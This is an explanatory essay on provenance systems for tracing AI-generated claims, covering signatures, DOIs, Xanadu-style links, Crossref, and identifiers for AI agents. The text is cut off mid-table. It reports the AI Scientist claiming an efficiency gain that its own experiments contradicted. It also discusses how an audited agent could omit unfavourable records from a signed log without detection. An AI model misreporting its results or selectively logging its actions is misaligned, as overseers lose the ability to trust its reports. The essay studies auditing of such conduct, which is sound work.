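# Can provenance systems make AI-generated claims traceable and auditable?

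## What tracing an AI system's claim requires

Provenance is a record of where something, such as a painting or a piece of police evidence, came from and what happened to it afterwards. For text that an AI system writes, the record would connect a statement to the system that produced it and to the documents it was based on. Hyperlinks, databases of identifiers, digital signatures, watermarks and activity logs can each supply part of this record. Interest in them comes largely from people who must rely on AI output or answer for it. Todd Carpenter directs NISO, a standards body for libraries and publishers. In NISO's *For AI Systems, Provenance Is Fundamental to Building Knowledge, Trust, and Assessment* (2026), he proposed provenance and attribution as the way to verify what generative AI produces.

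An invented example shows what tracing a claim would require. An AI research assistant tells a user that a drug cut deaths by 30%, citing a clinical trial. The user's colleague pastes the sentence into a briefing without the citation. A year later, the journal that published the trial retracts it.

An overseer is anyone charged with checking an AI system's output: an auditor, a regulator, a member of the developer's safety staff, an editor, or a user affected by the output. An overseer reading the briefing checks its claims, which are single statements that can be true or false. For each claim, she asks which system wrote it, whether anyone altered it, which source it is based on, and who has relied on it since.

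She needs an origin mark to learn which system wrote the sentence and whether anyone altered it. An origin mark is a sign in or on the output that identifies the system or device that made it. If the assistant wrote "by up to 30%" and the colleague cut "up to", a good enough mark would expose the edit. The mark would not help her find the trial, so she also needs a source trail, the chain of links from the claim back to the documents or data it rests on. To learn who has relied on the trial, she needs a link from the source to its users. The journal's editors retracted the trial, but they have no way to learn that the briefing exists.

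People use "provenance" for both a mark of who or what produced a text and a record of its sources, which causes confusion. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using 'Fuzzy Provenance' Solutions* uses the word for a verifiable sign of whether a human or an AI produced a text. COUNTER sets the rules for counting how often readers use scholarly publications. In its *Standards for Provenance, Attribution, and Usage in the AI Ecosystem* (2026), provenance is where the AI system got its content, and attribution is the credit for using it. If a law required provenance only in the memo's sense, an overseer could tell whether an AI wrote a claim but would not have the source needed to check it.

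### Links and identifiers

An ordinary web link is one-way. It is stored in the referring page, and the page it points to has no record of it. A reader can find and follow a two-way link from either end. In *Topology*, a note on the design of a hypertext web, Tim Berners-Lee compared the two and observed that the person who makes a link usually has one direction in mind, while another reader may care more about the reverse. A two-way system provides the reverse link with no extra work by the author. It also helps with upkeep, because anyone who deletes or moves a document can see which links will break.

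He worried that automatic reverse links might constrain an author who wants to steer the reader, and it was unclear how to add one to a protected database. As a compromise, he suggested that the system could create reverse links wherever permissions allow, or that a background process could collect them from a web of one-way links.

For the retracted trial, the reverse link is more useful because it would lead from the retraction to everyone who cited the trial. But a system can only create a reverse link from an existing citation, and the colleague dropped the citation. Even a flawless two-way system would miss the briefing unless pasting the text also copied the link.

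Links also break when documents move, because a web address identifies a location. A persistent identifier, such as the DOI attached to most journal articles, identifies the document itself, and a registry, a central database with common rules, stores its current address. A working DOI shows only that someone registered an object under that name. COUNTER describes a "DOI swap problem", in which an AI system produces a valid DOI that belongs to a different paper, so the overseer lands on a real article but the wrong one. The workshops behind the COUNTER report therefore proposed that scholarly content should enter AI systems with a content hash, a digital signature, the source location, the time of access and the version, as well as an identifier.

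### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function takes input of any length and returns a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256. NIST, the US standards agency, expects that with the functions it approves, nobody can feasibly compute an input that yields a hash chosen in advance, or find two different inputs with the same hash.

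Suppose the assistant's software stored a hash of the trial paper when retrieving it. If the overseer's copy has the same hash, the two files are identical. She can't tell from the match who wrote the paper, when it was written, or whether it is true, and a paper reporting a fabricated trial would pass the same check. A publisher who re-exports the paper with a new footer changes the hash, even if the findings stay the same. Because computing a hash requires no secret, anyone who replaces the file can also replace a hash stored next to it. The hash therefore has to be signed or stored where that person can't change it.

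Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may hold. She hashes the message and feeds the hash and the private key into an algorithm that produces the signature. The recipient hashes the message again and uses the public key to verify the signature. The check fails if the message has changed or the signature was made with a different key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, so a developer who signed a report could not easily disown it later.

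In the drug example, the developer's signature on the assistant's original report would establish who produced the report and whether it had been altered. It would not show whether the drug works, and it would not cover the one sentence in the briefing unless the overseer could get the whole signed file. She would also need independent reason to believe that the public key belongs to the developer, and the developer must have kept the private key secret. NIST states that the security of the whole system depends on that secrecy.

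Tracing a claim also depends on the mathematics behind digital signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include signature schemes. NIST's post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but a record about a drug trial may have to remain checkable for decades.

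### Answers from documents and answers from memory

Cryptography can protect a source trail without making it the right one, because the assistant may never have used the trial it cites.

A language model can answer a question in two ways. It can rely only on its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, which encode facts and patterns from an enormous body of text used in training. Or, in retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers.

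A system that retrieves documents can link its claims to them. Creative Commons' July 2026 article *Attribution in the Age of AI* describes how Anthropic's assistant Claude does this. The software splits retrieved material into chunks, each with its own identifier, the model cites the identifiers of chunks that support its statements, and the user sees them as clickable links. Nothing comparable exists for a base model, which works from its training alone, and COUNTER reports broad agreement that attribution from one is "currently intractable". Researchers can estimate which training documents mattered to an output, but Creative Commons notes that the estimates quickly become unreliable as models grow. NISO has therefore focused on systems that retrieve. Even so, in a study by the AI Disclosures Project that Creative Commons cites, more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models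 gave no attribution.

The two routes can also produce the same words. If the drug trial was famous, its abstract was probably in the training data, and the assistant could write "30%" from memory even with the paper in its input. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) is named for this situation, in which nobody can tell from the text alone which route the model took. If the model wrote from memory, the cited paper supports the claim but didn't cause it. That support may be enough for someone deciding whether to prescribe the drug, but someone investigating why the assistant keeps repeating a retracted result needs to know the cause. *ProvenAI* (2026) argues that an audit trail should show which documents the output was actually sensitive to.

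One could try to trace a claim by asking the model for its source. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the model's reply. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, such as what the capital of France is. When the document stated that the capital is Paris, the models answered "Paris" and named the document as their source. When the document was irrelevant, they still answered "Paris" but named their own knowledge as the source. The researchers kept the great majority of runs, which followed this pattern. In these runs, after the model had answered but before it was asked for its source, they edited its cache, which stores the results of processing the earlier text.

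Deleting or replacing the cached document never changed the reply. Replacing the cache for the question and answer with that from a run with a different document changed it every time, although the visible words stayed the same. So these models worked out where the answer came from using a trace left over from answering, rather than by looking at the document again. That is mildly encouraging, but Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such replies are accurate in general, and the trace may reflect that a supporting document was present more than that the model used it. The finding also offers little help with the briefing, because a model that receives only the pasted sentence has no trace of the original answer.

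### Traceable and auditable

A claim is traceable if a path leads from it back to its sources. It is auditable if someone independent can check that path and detect what is missing from it. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades how well a text's records support both. Its scale runs from no record, through informal notes and saved prompts, to full logs with the model's name and the intermediate drafts. The top level requires provenance that outsiders can verify, such as through signed metadata or a trusted third party's records. The proposal adds that a traceable process can still produce poor text.

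Full logs are not enough, partly because they take too much work to read. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, call a research agent (an AI system that searches, runs tools and writes reports by itself) auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The reviewers may use the output, the cited sources and a structured record of how claims connect to evidence. The agent fails if they have to rerun experiments or piece its reasoning together from logs. The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana, failed in this way. It reported that a method made training more efficient, although its own experiments showed that the method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer to run. The logs contained every step, but independent evaluators still spent hours studying them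 and the code to work out what had happened.

Rasheed and colleagues also distinguish provenance coverage, the share of claims with a complete path to a source, from provenance soundness, the share of citations whose source supports the claim. If the cited trial had measured hospital admissions instead of deaths, the assistant's sentence would still count towards coverage, but its citation would not count towards soundness.

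*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows from financial auditing and requires a claim to specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the exact version of the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our assistant cites reliable trials" does not meet these requirements. A version that could pass would cover every death rate the assistant reported in March, require that no journal had retracted the cited trial by the day of writing, and name the search log and retraction list used to decide it. The verdict can then be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are not enough to decide it.

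Who writes the records matters most. Suppose the assistant retrieved two favourable trials and a third that found no effect, but logged only the first two. The log would be identical to one written after retrieving only those two, and its hashes and signatures would still verify, so no procedure that reads only the log could detect the omission. Zhao proves more generally that if the audited party alone writes the records, no sound rule can conclude that every action complied. Proving a violation is easier, because one authenticated breach is enough.

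The remedy is a second record kept by another party. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log lists three outgoing emails, but the mail gateway's record lists four. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, so later edits can be detected. When the software running an agent kept such a log about itself, the chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers had planted, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the argument for an outside record hardly depends on it. The argument does assume that the second party records accurately and that the audited party cannot influence it. For the research assistant, the second record might be an outside search provider's list of queries and results, if the provider kept one and would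 share it.

### Five positions

Proposals for meeting these requirements fall into five groups. The first, following Ted Nelson's hypertext design Xanadu, would link every quotation to its original so that readers can go from either one to the other. The second would give papers, people and claims permanent identifiers in central registries, as much of scholarly publishing already does for papers. The third would mark the output itself with its origin, using watermarks or signed files such as those under the industry standard C2PA. The fourth would have the AI system record its sources while it produces the answer, so that nobody has to reconstruct them later. The fifth would check each claim against the evidence, regardless of who or what wrote it.

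## The case for two-way links between every quotation and its source

Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", began designing a replacement for the paper document in 1960. His project, Xanadu, is a publishing system in which every quotation stays connected to the passage it came from. *The Curse of Xanadu*, Gary Wolf's 1995 article in *Wired*, called it the longest-running vaporware story in the history of the computer industry, but failing to ship a design doesn't make it unsound.

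In *Xanalogical Structure, Needed Now More than Ever*, Nelson (1999) complained that the Web had reduced hypertext to one-way links that break whenever pages move. In Xanadu, his own hypertext system, a reader could step from any quotation to its original context, and from any passage to everything that reuses it or comments on it. Someone overseeing AI output could then use one structure to find both a claim's sources and its later users.

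### Documents as lists of pointers

When someone copies a sentence from one ordinary text file into another, the second file stores a new copy of the characters, and the computer keeps no record of the connection between the two files. Nelson's example is email, where a reply marks the quoted lines with angle brackets but loses the message around them.

In Xanadu, published text goes into a shared pool, where every character has a permanent address. A document is what Nelson calls a content list, a list of pointers to stretches of text in that pool. To display the document, the software fetches the stretches in order. Nelson compares this to film editing, where the edit list names pieces of footage and the negative stays in the vault.

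With transclusion, an author quotes a passage not by copying it but by adding a pointer that displays the original characters.

Suppose the drug trial contains the sentence "Deaths fell by 30% in the treated group.", which is 40 characters long, and the research assistant quotes it word for word. With simplified addresses, the content lists might be:

| Document | Content list |
|---|---|
| Trial paper | 1–40,000 |
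| Assistant's report | 50,001–50,600, then 12,001–12,040, then 50,601–51,500 |
| Briefing | 60,001–60,900, then 12,001–12,040, then 60,901–62,000 |

The sentence is stored once, at addresses 12,001 to 12,040. To find every document that uses it, the software looks for content lists that overlap this range, and it finds all three. The colleague who pasted the sentence into the briefing did not need to add a citation, because pasting inserts a pointer to these addresses.

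Editing never overwrites anything. If the researchers discover that the figure should have been 3%, they publish a second version without the zero at address 12,017. The new content list is 1–12,016 followed by 12,018–40,000. The zero stays in the pool, so the briefing still reads "30%". Software can compare the two versions and highlight the change, but it does not correct the briefing. This mostly helps an auditor, who can see what the briefing said when people relied on it.

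### Finding a passage after edits

Xanadu's addresses, called tumblers, are strings of whole numbers. In the tumbler 3.0.7.0.12.0.1.401, zeros separate the fields, which identify server 3, user 7, document 12, and character 401 of the document's text. The holder of an address can subdivide it by adding more numbers, so addresses never run out. Nelson calls the scheme "rootless" and contrasts it with Internet domain names, which depend on a central authority and have caused political quarrels.

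A character's permanent address differs from its position in a particular version. In the corrected trial paper, the percent sign is the 12,017th character, but its permanent address is still 12,018. The software must convert positions into permanent addresses to display a document, and permanent addresses into positions to find quotations.

Xanadu does this with a tree structure called an enfilade. Each branch covers a stretch of text and stores its offset from the branch above and the range of addresses below it. To find a character's position, the software starts at the top of the tree and adds up the offsets on the way down. When an author inserts 67 characters near the start of a book, the software changes the offsets of a few branches and leaves the thousands of characters below them alone. The ranges speed up searches because the software can skip any branch whose range does not overlap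 the passage it is looking for.

In the simplest enfilades, the work needed for an edit grows roughly with the logarithm of the document's size. If each branch splits in two, a document a thousand times longer needs only about ten more levels. Versions can also share branches, so a new version takes up little more space than its changes.

Finding every reuse of a passage is a bigger job, because the software has to compare the content lists of all documents. Nelson called this "a serious combinatorial challenge". The project built two designs to handle it, and Nelson suggested that search engines or the Internet Archive might also do this.

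### Links that anyone can add

Transclusion connects two appearances of the same text. A criticism and the passage it criticises are different texts, so connecting them requires a link. In Nelson's design, a link is a separate record with its own address. It lists the characters of text at each end and the type of connection, such as "comment".

He gives an example of how such a link survives editing. Adam publishes 300 characters, and Barker attaches a comment to characters 101–200. Adam inserts 67 characters in a second version, then deletes characters 101–166 in a third. The link record never changes. For each version, the software works out which of the original hundred characters remain and displays the comment beside them. In the third version, only characters 167–200 of that hundred are left. If Adam had deleted them all, the reader could have gone back to an earlier version.

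The comment may no longer make sense. For example, an author who adds "It is false that" before a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves every link to it in place. Nelson accepts this. He says that meaning can only be presumed to carry over between versions, and he relies on readers to notice when it has not.

*The Open Society and Its Media* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 1994), written by people who worked on Xanadu's software, explains why links of this kind matter for public debate. A link should be fine-grained, so that a critic can attach it to the exact words she disputes. If someone mentions the fourth law of thermodynamics, the critic can attach a note to that phrase saying no such law exists. The link should be two-way, so that readers of the original can find her note. It should also be extrinsic, so that she can add it without editing the original, which she usually has no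 right to do. If she annotated her own copy instead, readers of the original would never see her note.

They argue that one-way links can make disagreements worse. Students who follow the citations in their own school's papers reach the rival work that their school has criticised most effectively. These students rarely come across the rivals' best criticisms of their own school, so each honest attempt to read both sides leaves them more confident in their own side. Two-way links would lead them to those criticisms.

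Readers could also see when nobody has answered an argument, which is hard to tell from printed journals. A lack of replies is only informative if enough capable people have read the passage, which is probably not true of most passages.

Links are more powerful when combined with transclusion, because they attach to the characters in the pool and not to any one document. A criticism of the trial's sentence therefore appears in the trial paper, the assistant's report and the briefing, even if people wrote those documents before the criticism existed. Miller and colleagues describe knowledge as evolving as people propose ideas, spread them and weed out the bad ones through criticism. If a quoted passage appeared without its criticisms, people could keep repeating a false claim without readers seeing the objections to it, which is how the retracted death rate remains in the briefing.

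Xanadu uses detectors, which are standing requests for notification, to prompt readers to look at a document again. A link detector notifies its owner when someone attaches a new link to a passage, and a revision detector does so when a new version appears. In Miller and colleagues' demonstration, set in an invented company, a marketing manager attaches a new requirement to one component in a technical plan but forgets to phone the engineer. The engineer's link detector alerts her, and she changes the component to a more expensive metal. The budget manager has a revision detector on the plan, so he learns of the change, compares the versions and updates the costs.

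Popular passages, such as the First Amendment in Miller and colleagues' example, would attract huge numbers of worthless links. They propose letting readers endorse links under their own names and filter links by type and endorser. The results would then depend on which endorsers a reader chooses, and someone who trusts only the drug's enthusiasts might filter out the retraction.

### What ran and what was planned

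Miller and colleagues reported in 1994 that links, transclusion, versions, detectors, permissions and filtering worked on their server. The server had bugs and some performance problems, and the user interface was only good enough to show that the features were real. Users could also use Xanadu to view documents stored in other systems and add links between them, although those systems had no record of the links.

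Xanadu still lacked a connection between servers. Each one was "still an island", so a company workgroup could link its own documents to each other but not to those on another group's server. The developers planned to join the servers soon after releasing their first product. They wanted a reader to be able to follow a link to a document in Tokyo and notice only a short delay.

Nelson counts at least ten Xanadu designs that reached some stage of demonstration or delivery. He describes the 1988 version as a distributed system but lists work that remained to be done on it. A 1998 demonstration displayed two documents side by side and connected the matching passages with lines that moved as the reader scrolled. It could not edit or save the connections.

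This is decent evidence that the data model works on a single server, but much weaker evidence that it would work worldwide, because strangers running independent servers would have to keep each other's links up to date. The builders of Hyper-G, another early hypertext system, also worked on that problem.

### Identity, payment and audit

The Xanadu project published 17 rules for its systems. Several require every server, user and document to have a unique and secure identifier. Another requires that readers can see a link and follow it from all its ends. Anyone who publishes a document also gives others permission to link to it, so an author cannot refuse a critic's links. Miller and colleagues' version attaches an identity to every action and has no official truths, "only who said what". In the drug example, an overseer could see who published the sentence, who quoted it and who attached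 the retraction, but would have to judge for herself which of them to believe.

The rules also allow an author to charge a royalty on any part of a document, including parts that others transclude. Nelson later developed this into a scheme he calls transcopyright. A publisher who joins gives everyone advance permission to include any amount of its text in their content lists, so the colleague never has to negotiate. When a reader opens the briefing, her software receives the content list and then requests the quoted sentence from a server that the publisher runs or has authorised. The publisher can then charge her a tiny sum in proportion to the length of the passage.

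Nelson rejects the objection that two-way links would need a live connection to a single original. Several servers can hold the same passage, provided they keep its permanent address. A harder problem is that a writer who wants to spare her readers the fee can retype the sentence without the link.

The rule on auditing is poorly suited to oversight because it requires every transaction to be secure and "auditable only by the parties to that transaction". This keeps other people from finding out what readers read, but it also excludes independent auditors. When the research assistant fetches the trial, the publisher's server could record the request. Zhao calls for this kind of outside record, but an overseer would still need the publisher or the developer to hand it over.

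### Faster correction of error

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, also designed one of Xanadu's data structures. In his 1987 paper "Hypertext Publishing and the Evolution of Knowledge", he argued that two-way links would help society correct its mistakes. Like Miller and colleagues, he started from an evolutionary view of knowledge. If knowledge improves through criticism, a medium that delivers criticism sooner should improve it faster.

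In a short review of Drexler's paper, Breeden explains that criticism of a bad idea can take up to a year to appear in print, whereas a hypertext system could deliver it immediately. Drexler wanted a public system with royalties, filters that each reader can set, and two-way links that could point to single sentences. He expected it to help most with questions such as acid rain, where chemists, economists and political scientists need to find each other's objections.

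Drexler (2006) returned to the subject in a letter that opens *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his book. He wrote that the Web had grown explosively, but that readers of a controversial document still could not easily see the best-rated criticisms of it. Critics therefore could not respond where it would matter most, and the Web presented "knowledge and nonsense almost as equals".

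Drexler argues for the links but offers no measurements. The argument is strongest where a correction already exists but fails to reach the people who need it, as with the drug briefing. Links do less to uncover errors. In the example, a year passes before the journal retracts the trial. Sentence-level links might have let a sceptical statistician attach her doubts in the first month, but someone would still have had to check the data. The same links would also deliver bad criticism faster, so much of Drexler's case depends on the filters.

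### How the retraction would reach the briefing

Suppose the journal, the assistant's developer and the colleague all use a Xanadu-style system that spans their servers. The record would contain every version of the three content lists and show who published each one. When the journal retracts the trial, it publishes a notice at addresses 70,001–70,500. It then adds a "retraction" link from the notice to the whole trial paper, addresses 1–40,000.

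The briefing includes addresses 12,001–12,040, which fall within that range, so an overseer who opens it sees the retraction beside the sentence about deaths. If the colleague put a link detector on the briefing, it should alert her when the journal adds the link, even if nobody has opened the briefing, because the detector covers the quoted characters as well as her own.

The journal's editors could also start from the trial and list the documents that quote it, but only those they have permission to read. The list would leave out a confidential briefing, though the briefing's readers would still see the retraction if the notice was public.

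With precise links, a reader can miss a relevant notice. Suppose the editors attach the notice only to the faulty data table, at addresses 20,001–21,000. This range does not overlap the quoted sentence, so the notice does not appear in the briefing, even though the sentence depends on the table. The system can match characters, but it does not record which statements depend on which data unless someone adds that link too.

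### When the model uses its own words

The example works because the assistant quoted the trial by pointer, but language models normally generate new text. If the assistant writes "the drug cut deaths by 30%", Xanadu gives those characters new addresses, and a search for overlaps with the trial finds nothing. The same happens if the model reproduces the trial's exact words, because transclusion depends on where the characters came from, not on whether they match.

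A developer could make the assistant insert direct quotations by pointer. But people largely use research assistants to summarise and combine sources, and a summary consists of new sentences, which carry no such pointer. The developer (through the assistant's software), the user or a later checker must therefore assert the link between each sentence and its source.

An asserted link is weaker evidence than a transclusion, which shows the source's own words, so a reader does not have to trust anyone's account of where they came from. An asserted link may point to a paper that the model never used or that does not support the claim. Xanadu would identify whoever added the link, which would help an overseer assign responsibility but not judge whether the link is correct.

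A reader may miss the retraction even when the link is correct. Suppose the assistant links its paraphrase to the trial, and the colleague transcludes the paraphrase, along with its link, into her briefing. The journal attaches its notice to the trial's characters, none of which appear in the briefing, so her detector does not go off. To find the retraction, she or her software must follow the link back to the trial and check for new links there. If another AI system then summarises the briefing, its readers are two steps away from the retraction, and each step works only if someone has asserted a correct link.

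### Tracing influence and inferring links

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has extended Nelson's idea of payment to AI. In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, he argued that two-way links would have let people earn money when others used their data. In "There Is No A.I.", a 2023 essay in *The New Yorker*, he applied this idea to large models and called it "data dignity". When a model produced something valuable, its operator would identify the people whose work had the most distinctive influence on the output, then credit and perhaps pay them. If a user asked for an animated film about their children in an oil-painted world of talking cats, the credits might go to certain painters, cat portraitists and voice actors. Lanier would start with a few important contributors and add more over time.

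Xanadu can calculate a royalty exactly because it can count the characters it delivers. Data dignity has no quoted passage to count, so it has to rely on training-data attribution, which gives shaky estimates of which training documents mattered to an output. Influence is also somewhat different from what the overseer wants to know. The documents that most influenced the claim about deaths might be news stories that repeated the result, and paying the journalists would not help her find out that the journal had retracted the trial.

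Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, addresses the overseer's question more directly in *Design Sketches* (2025), which proposes a tool for "provenance tracing" across news articles, research papers, social media posts and AI output. A reader could select any claim and see the chain of citations behind it, the original data, the assumptions about method and a reliability score for each step. In a later post, *Some tools for collective epistemics*, Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2026) hoped that such tools would reward honesty by making it easier for people to tell what to trust.

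The tool would first split a document into individual claims, marking whether each is new or comes from elsewhere and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion. It would then follow explicit citations from source to source and estimate likely connections where an author gives no citation. Another component would calculate reliability scores from the quality of the sources at each level, taking account of conflicts of interest and circular citations. Public databases would store the results so that other applications could use them.

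Nelson's Xanadu preserves connections that people make inside it. Forethought's system would usefully go further by trying to reconstruct connections that people failed to make. For example, it could examine the briefing, which contains the pasted sentence without a citation, and suggest that the 30% figure came from the retracted trial.

A link that the tool guesses may be wrong. If two trials of a drug reported a 30% fall in deaths and the journal retracted only one, the tool might link a claim to the retracted one and discredit it when it is sound. Readers would need to see which links an author had recorded and which the tool had guessed, particularly because a wrong guess would affect the reliability score of every later claim that rests on it.

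Running the tool could also be expensive. Forethought estimates the cost of a simpler tool that flags misleading rhetoric as people read. With five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per call, an hour's reading of 30 pages would take 3 million tokens. At 2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars. Tracing a claim through several layers of sources would probably take more work per sentence, although readers could share the results through a public database.

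## The case for central registries of papers, people and claims

Scholarly publishing already has links from sources to the works that cite them, across thousands of publishers with separate servers. Publishers send descriptions of their articles to a central registry, which works out which articles cite which, instead of connecting their servers to each other as Xanadu's developers planned to do. The main registry for journal articles is Crossref, a non-profit organisation whose members are mostly publishers. Its original purpose was to let them link from their reference lists to each other's articles without signing hundreds of separate agreements.

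### From a reference list to a two-way link

Suppose a publisher is about to publish the drug trial. It first chooses a DOI, say 10.1234/trial. Crossref assigned the publisher the prefix before the slash, and the publisher can choose the rest. The publisher then sends Crossref a file with the DOI, the article's current web address, and metadata such as the authors, journal, year and first page. The file can also include the article's reference list, or the publisher can send the list later.

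When a reader clicks on the DOI, a central resolver looks up the article's address and redirects her browser to the publisher's page. Publishers that move an article have to update its address in one central record, and some forget to.

Crossref's *Cited by overview* gives an example of how a cited article can link back to the article that cites it. Publisher A registers a 2007 article by John Smith, which starts on page 100 of volume 21 of *Good Science*. Publisher B later registers another article and deposits its reference list, in which one entry lists Smith, *Good Science*, 2007 and page 100, but no DOI. Crossref matches the entry to the metadata for Smith's article and records the citation. Publisher A can then retrieve the second article's record and display a link to that article beside Smith's.

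Authors only have to cite in the ordinary way. This is close to Berners-Lee's compromise, in which a background process collects reverse links from a web of one-way links. Crossref also updates the matches as new articles come in and notifies members of new links, a rough equivalent of Xanadu's link detectors.

Crossref (2017) counted 509 publishers in its Cited-by service. They had deposited the references of 32 million articles, yielding 650 million matches, or about 20 per article. This is much better evidence that two-way links can work at scale than Xanadu ever produced, but these links connect only whole articles. A match does not record which sentence relies on the cited article, or whether the citing article accepts or disputes its result.

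The coverage also has gaps, because an article without deposited references never appears in a list of citing works. Crossref requires publishers to deposit references if they take part in Cited-by, but only encourages other members to do so. Crossref shows everyone how many citations a work has, while Cited-by gives participating members the list of citing works. An overseer who is not a member can still rebuild that list with some effort, because Crossref made all deposited references public in 2022.

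### Attaching a retraction

When the journal retracts the trial, it publishes a notice with its own DOI, say 10.1234/notice. The publisher lists the DOI being updated (10.1234/trial), the type of update (retraction) and the date it took effect in the notice's metadata. The trial's DOI keeps working, so people who follow old citations still reach the paper, which the publisher should have marked as retracted.

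Software can find the retraction notice without reading the page by querying Crossref's public interface for the record of 10.1234/trial. It can also request all recent retractions. Publishers often neglect to deposit this metadata, so in 2023 Crossref acquired the database of Retraction Watch, whose staff collect retractions by hand, and has since added those entries to the same interface.

An AI developer could keep a list of the DOIs its research assistant had cited, compare it with new retractions every week, and warn the users who received those answers. In the drug example, checking the trial's DOI only while answering would find nothing wrong, because the retraction came a year later. With weekly checks, the user would get a warning, but would then have to remember that a colleague had copied the sentence.

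A retraction is also easier to handle than a correction, because it withdraws the whole paper. If the journal corrected only one table, neither the metadata nor a Xanadu link to that table would show which of the paper's claims the correction affects.

### Why a model has no ORCID

Registries also need to distinguish researchers who share a name. ORCID gives each researcher who registers a 16-digit identifier, and the researcher, her employer and her publishers can link jobs and papers to it. An ORCID record links these papers to one account holder but does not establish who that person is, because ORCID does not check identity documents at registration.

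Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) object in *IDs for AI Systems* that nobody can reliably verify a claim to a particular ORCID. This is slightly too harsh, because many journals ask authors to log in to ORCID when they submit a paper. Logging in shows that the submitter controls the account, but not that the account belongs to the person it names.

ORCID is for people, and a model would fit badly into it because one model runs in a huge number of separate conversations at once, which a single identifier would lump together. Responsibility is also a problem. A researcher whose name is on a faulty paper can be asked to explain it ten years later, but the Committee on Publication Ethics bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility. Most publishers follow this position, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026).

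The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computer science, has stricter rules. It requires every author to be an identifiable human who takes full responsibility for the work, and it does not allow collective authorship, so neither a model nor its company can be an author.

Authors and AI companies have begun to test these limits. In February 2026, four physicists who had used ChatGPT extensively posted a paper that listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a fifth author "on behalf of" the model (Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, *What does generative AI mean for science?*). The technical paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, lists "OpenAI" as its only author.

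When OpenAI released ten AI-generated results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, its staff took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but attributed the arguments to the AI system. The company argued that putting human names on an entirely AI-generated proof would misrepresent how the result came about, according to a statement quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*.

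This separates credit from responsibility. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a June 2026 statement endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, includes among its values that results have specific authors who both take credit for them and answer for their correctness. The Next Web reports that it also asks mathematicians to disclose their AI use and to refuse authorship to AI systems. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) also rejects AI authorship, because such agents cannot bear moral responsibility. The scientists who use them must therefore supervise them, disclose what the agents contributed, and respond to questions about the work.

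According to Torres's (2026) summary in *No. 031*, the mathematician Max Lieblich objects that requiring disclosure of AI use treats it as shameful, and he would make an AI system a coauthor when its contribution is substantial.

For oversight, the dispute over credit matters less than whether the record shows what produced the text and who will answer for it. A paper signed only by humans can hide a model's contribution, and one signed only "OpenAI" names no person to ask. Disclosing AI use can fill the first gap, and the practice is spreading quickly. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami) reports that the share had been 4% in April 2026, and that 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. But most disclosures are sentences in the papers, so software can't look them up the way it can look up a retraction.

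### Identifiers for AI systems

Chan and colleagues propose a different kind of identifier for AI. Each ID covers one instance, which is roughly a single chat session with one user. A regenerated response counts as a new instance. The ID consists of a unique string and attributes such as the model's documentation, known incidents, or a link to the instance that started this one.

The last attribute would help most with chains of AI agents. In Chan and colleagues' example, a user sets up an agent to run phone scams, and it creates sub-agents, perhaps with several companies. A telephone service records the ID of each sub-agent that places a call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Investigators might also find the user without IDs by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs could mainly save time.

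Anyone who receives such an ID has to check that an attacker hasn't altered it in transit, invented it and attributed it to a reputable company, or taken it from a different AI system. Chan and colleagues suggest encrypted connections against alteration, digital signatures against invented IDs, and C2PA's method of binding a record to a particular output against IDs taken from other systems. Even an ID that passes these checks can list the wrong attributes. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model.

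If the research assistant's report carried an ID, an overseer could use it to ask the developer for that session's log. The pasted sentence would lose the ID unless the assistant had also hidden it in the text as a watermark, and Chan and colleagues are unsure how well a watermark would withstand removal. A user can also keep two instances from being linked by copying text from one session into another, or avoid IDs entirely by running a model on her own hardware.

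Services could refuse agents that have no ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that this is easier for a service that expects only agents than for one that also deals with ordinary software, which has no IDs. It also warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where AI systems move money or contact people. Most answers that a research assistant writes fall outside those uses.

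### A record for a single claim

DOIs identify papers, but an overseer wants to trace individual claims. A nanopublication is a claim published on its own, in a form that software can search. It has three small graphs, each a set of statements with a subject, a relation and an object. The assertion graph contains the claim, the provenance graph records where the claim came from, and the publication information graph records who published the nanopublication and when.

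The claim about the drug could look like this, with the relations in plain words instead of code:

| Graph | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
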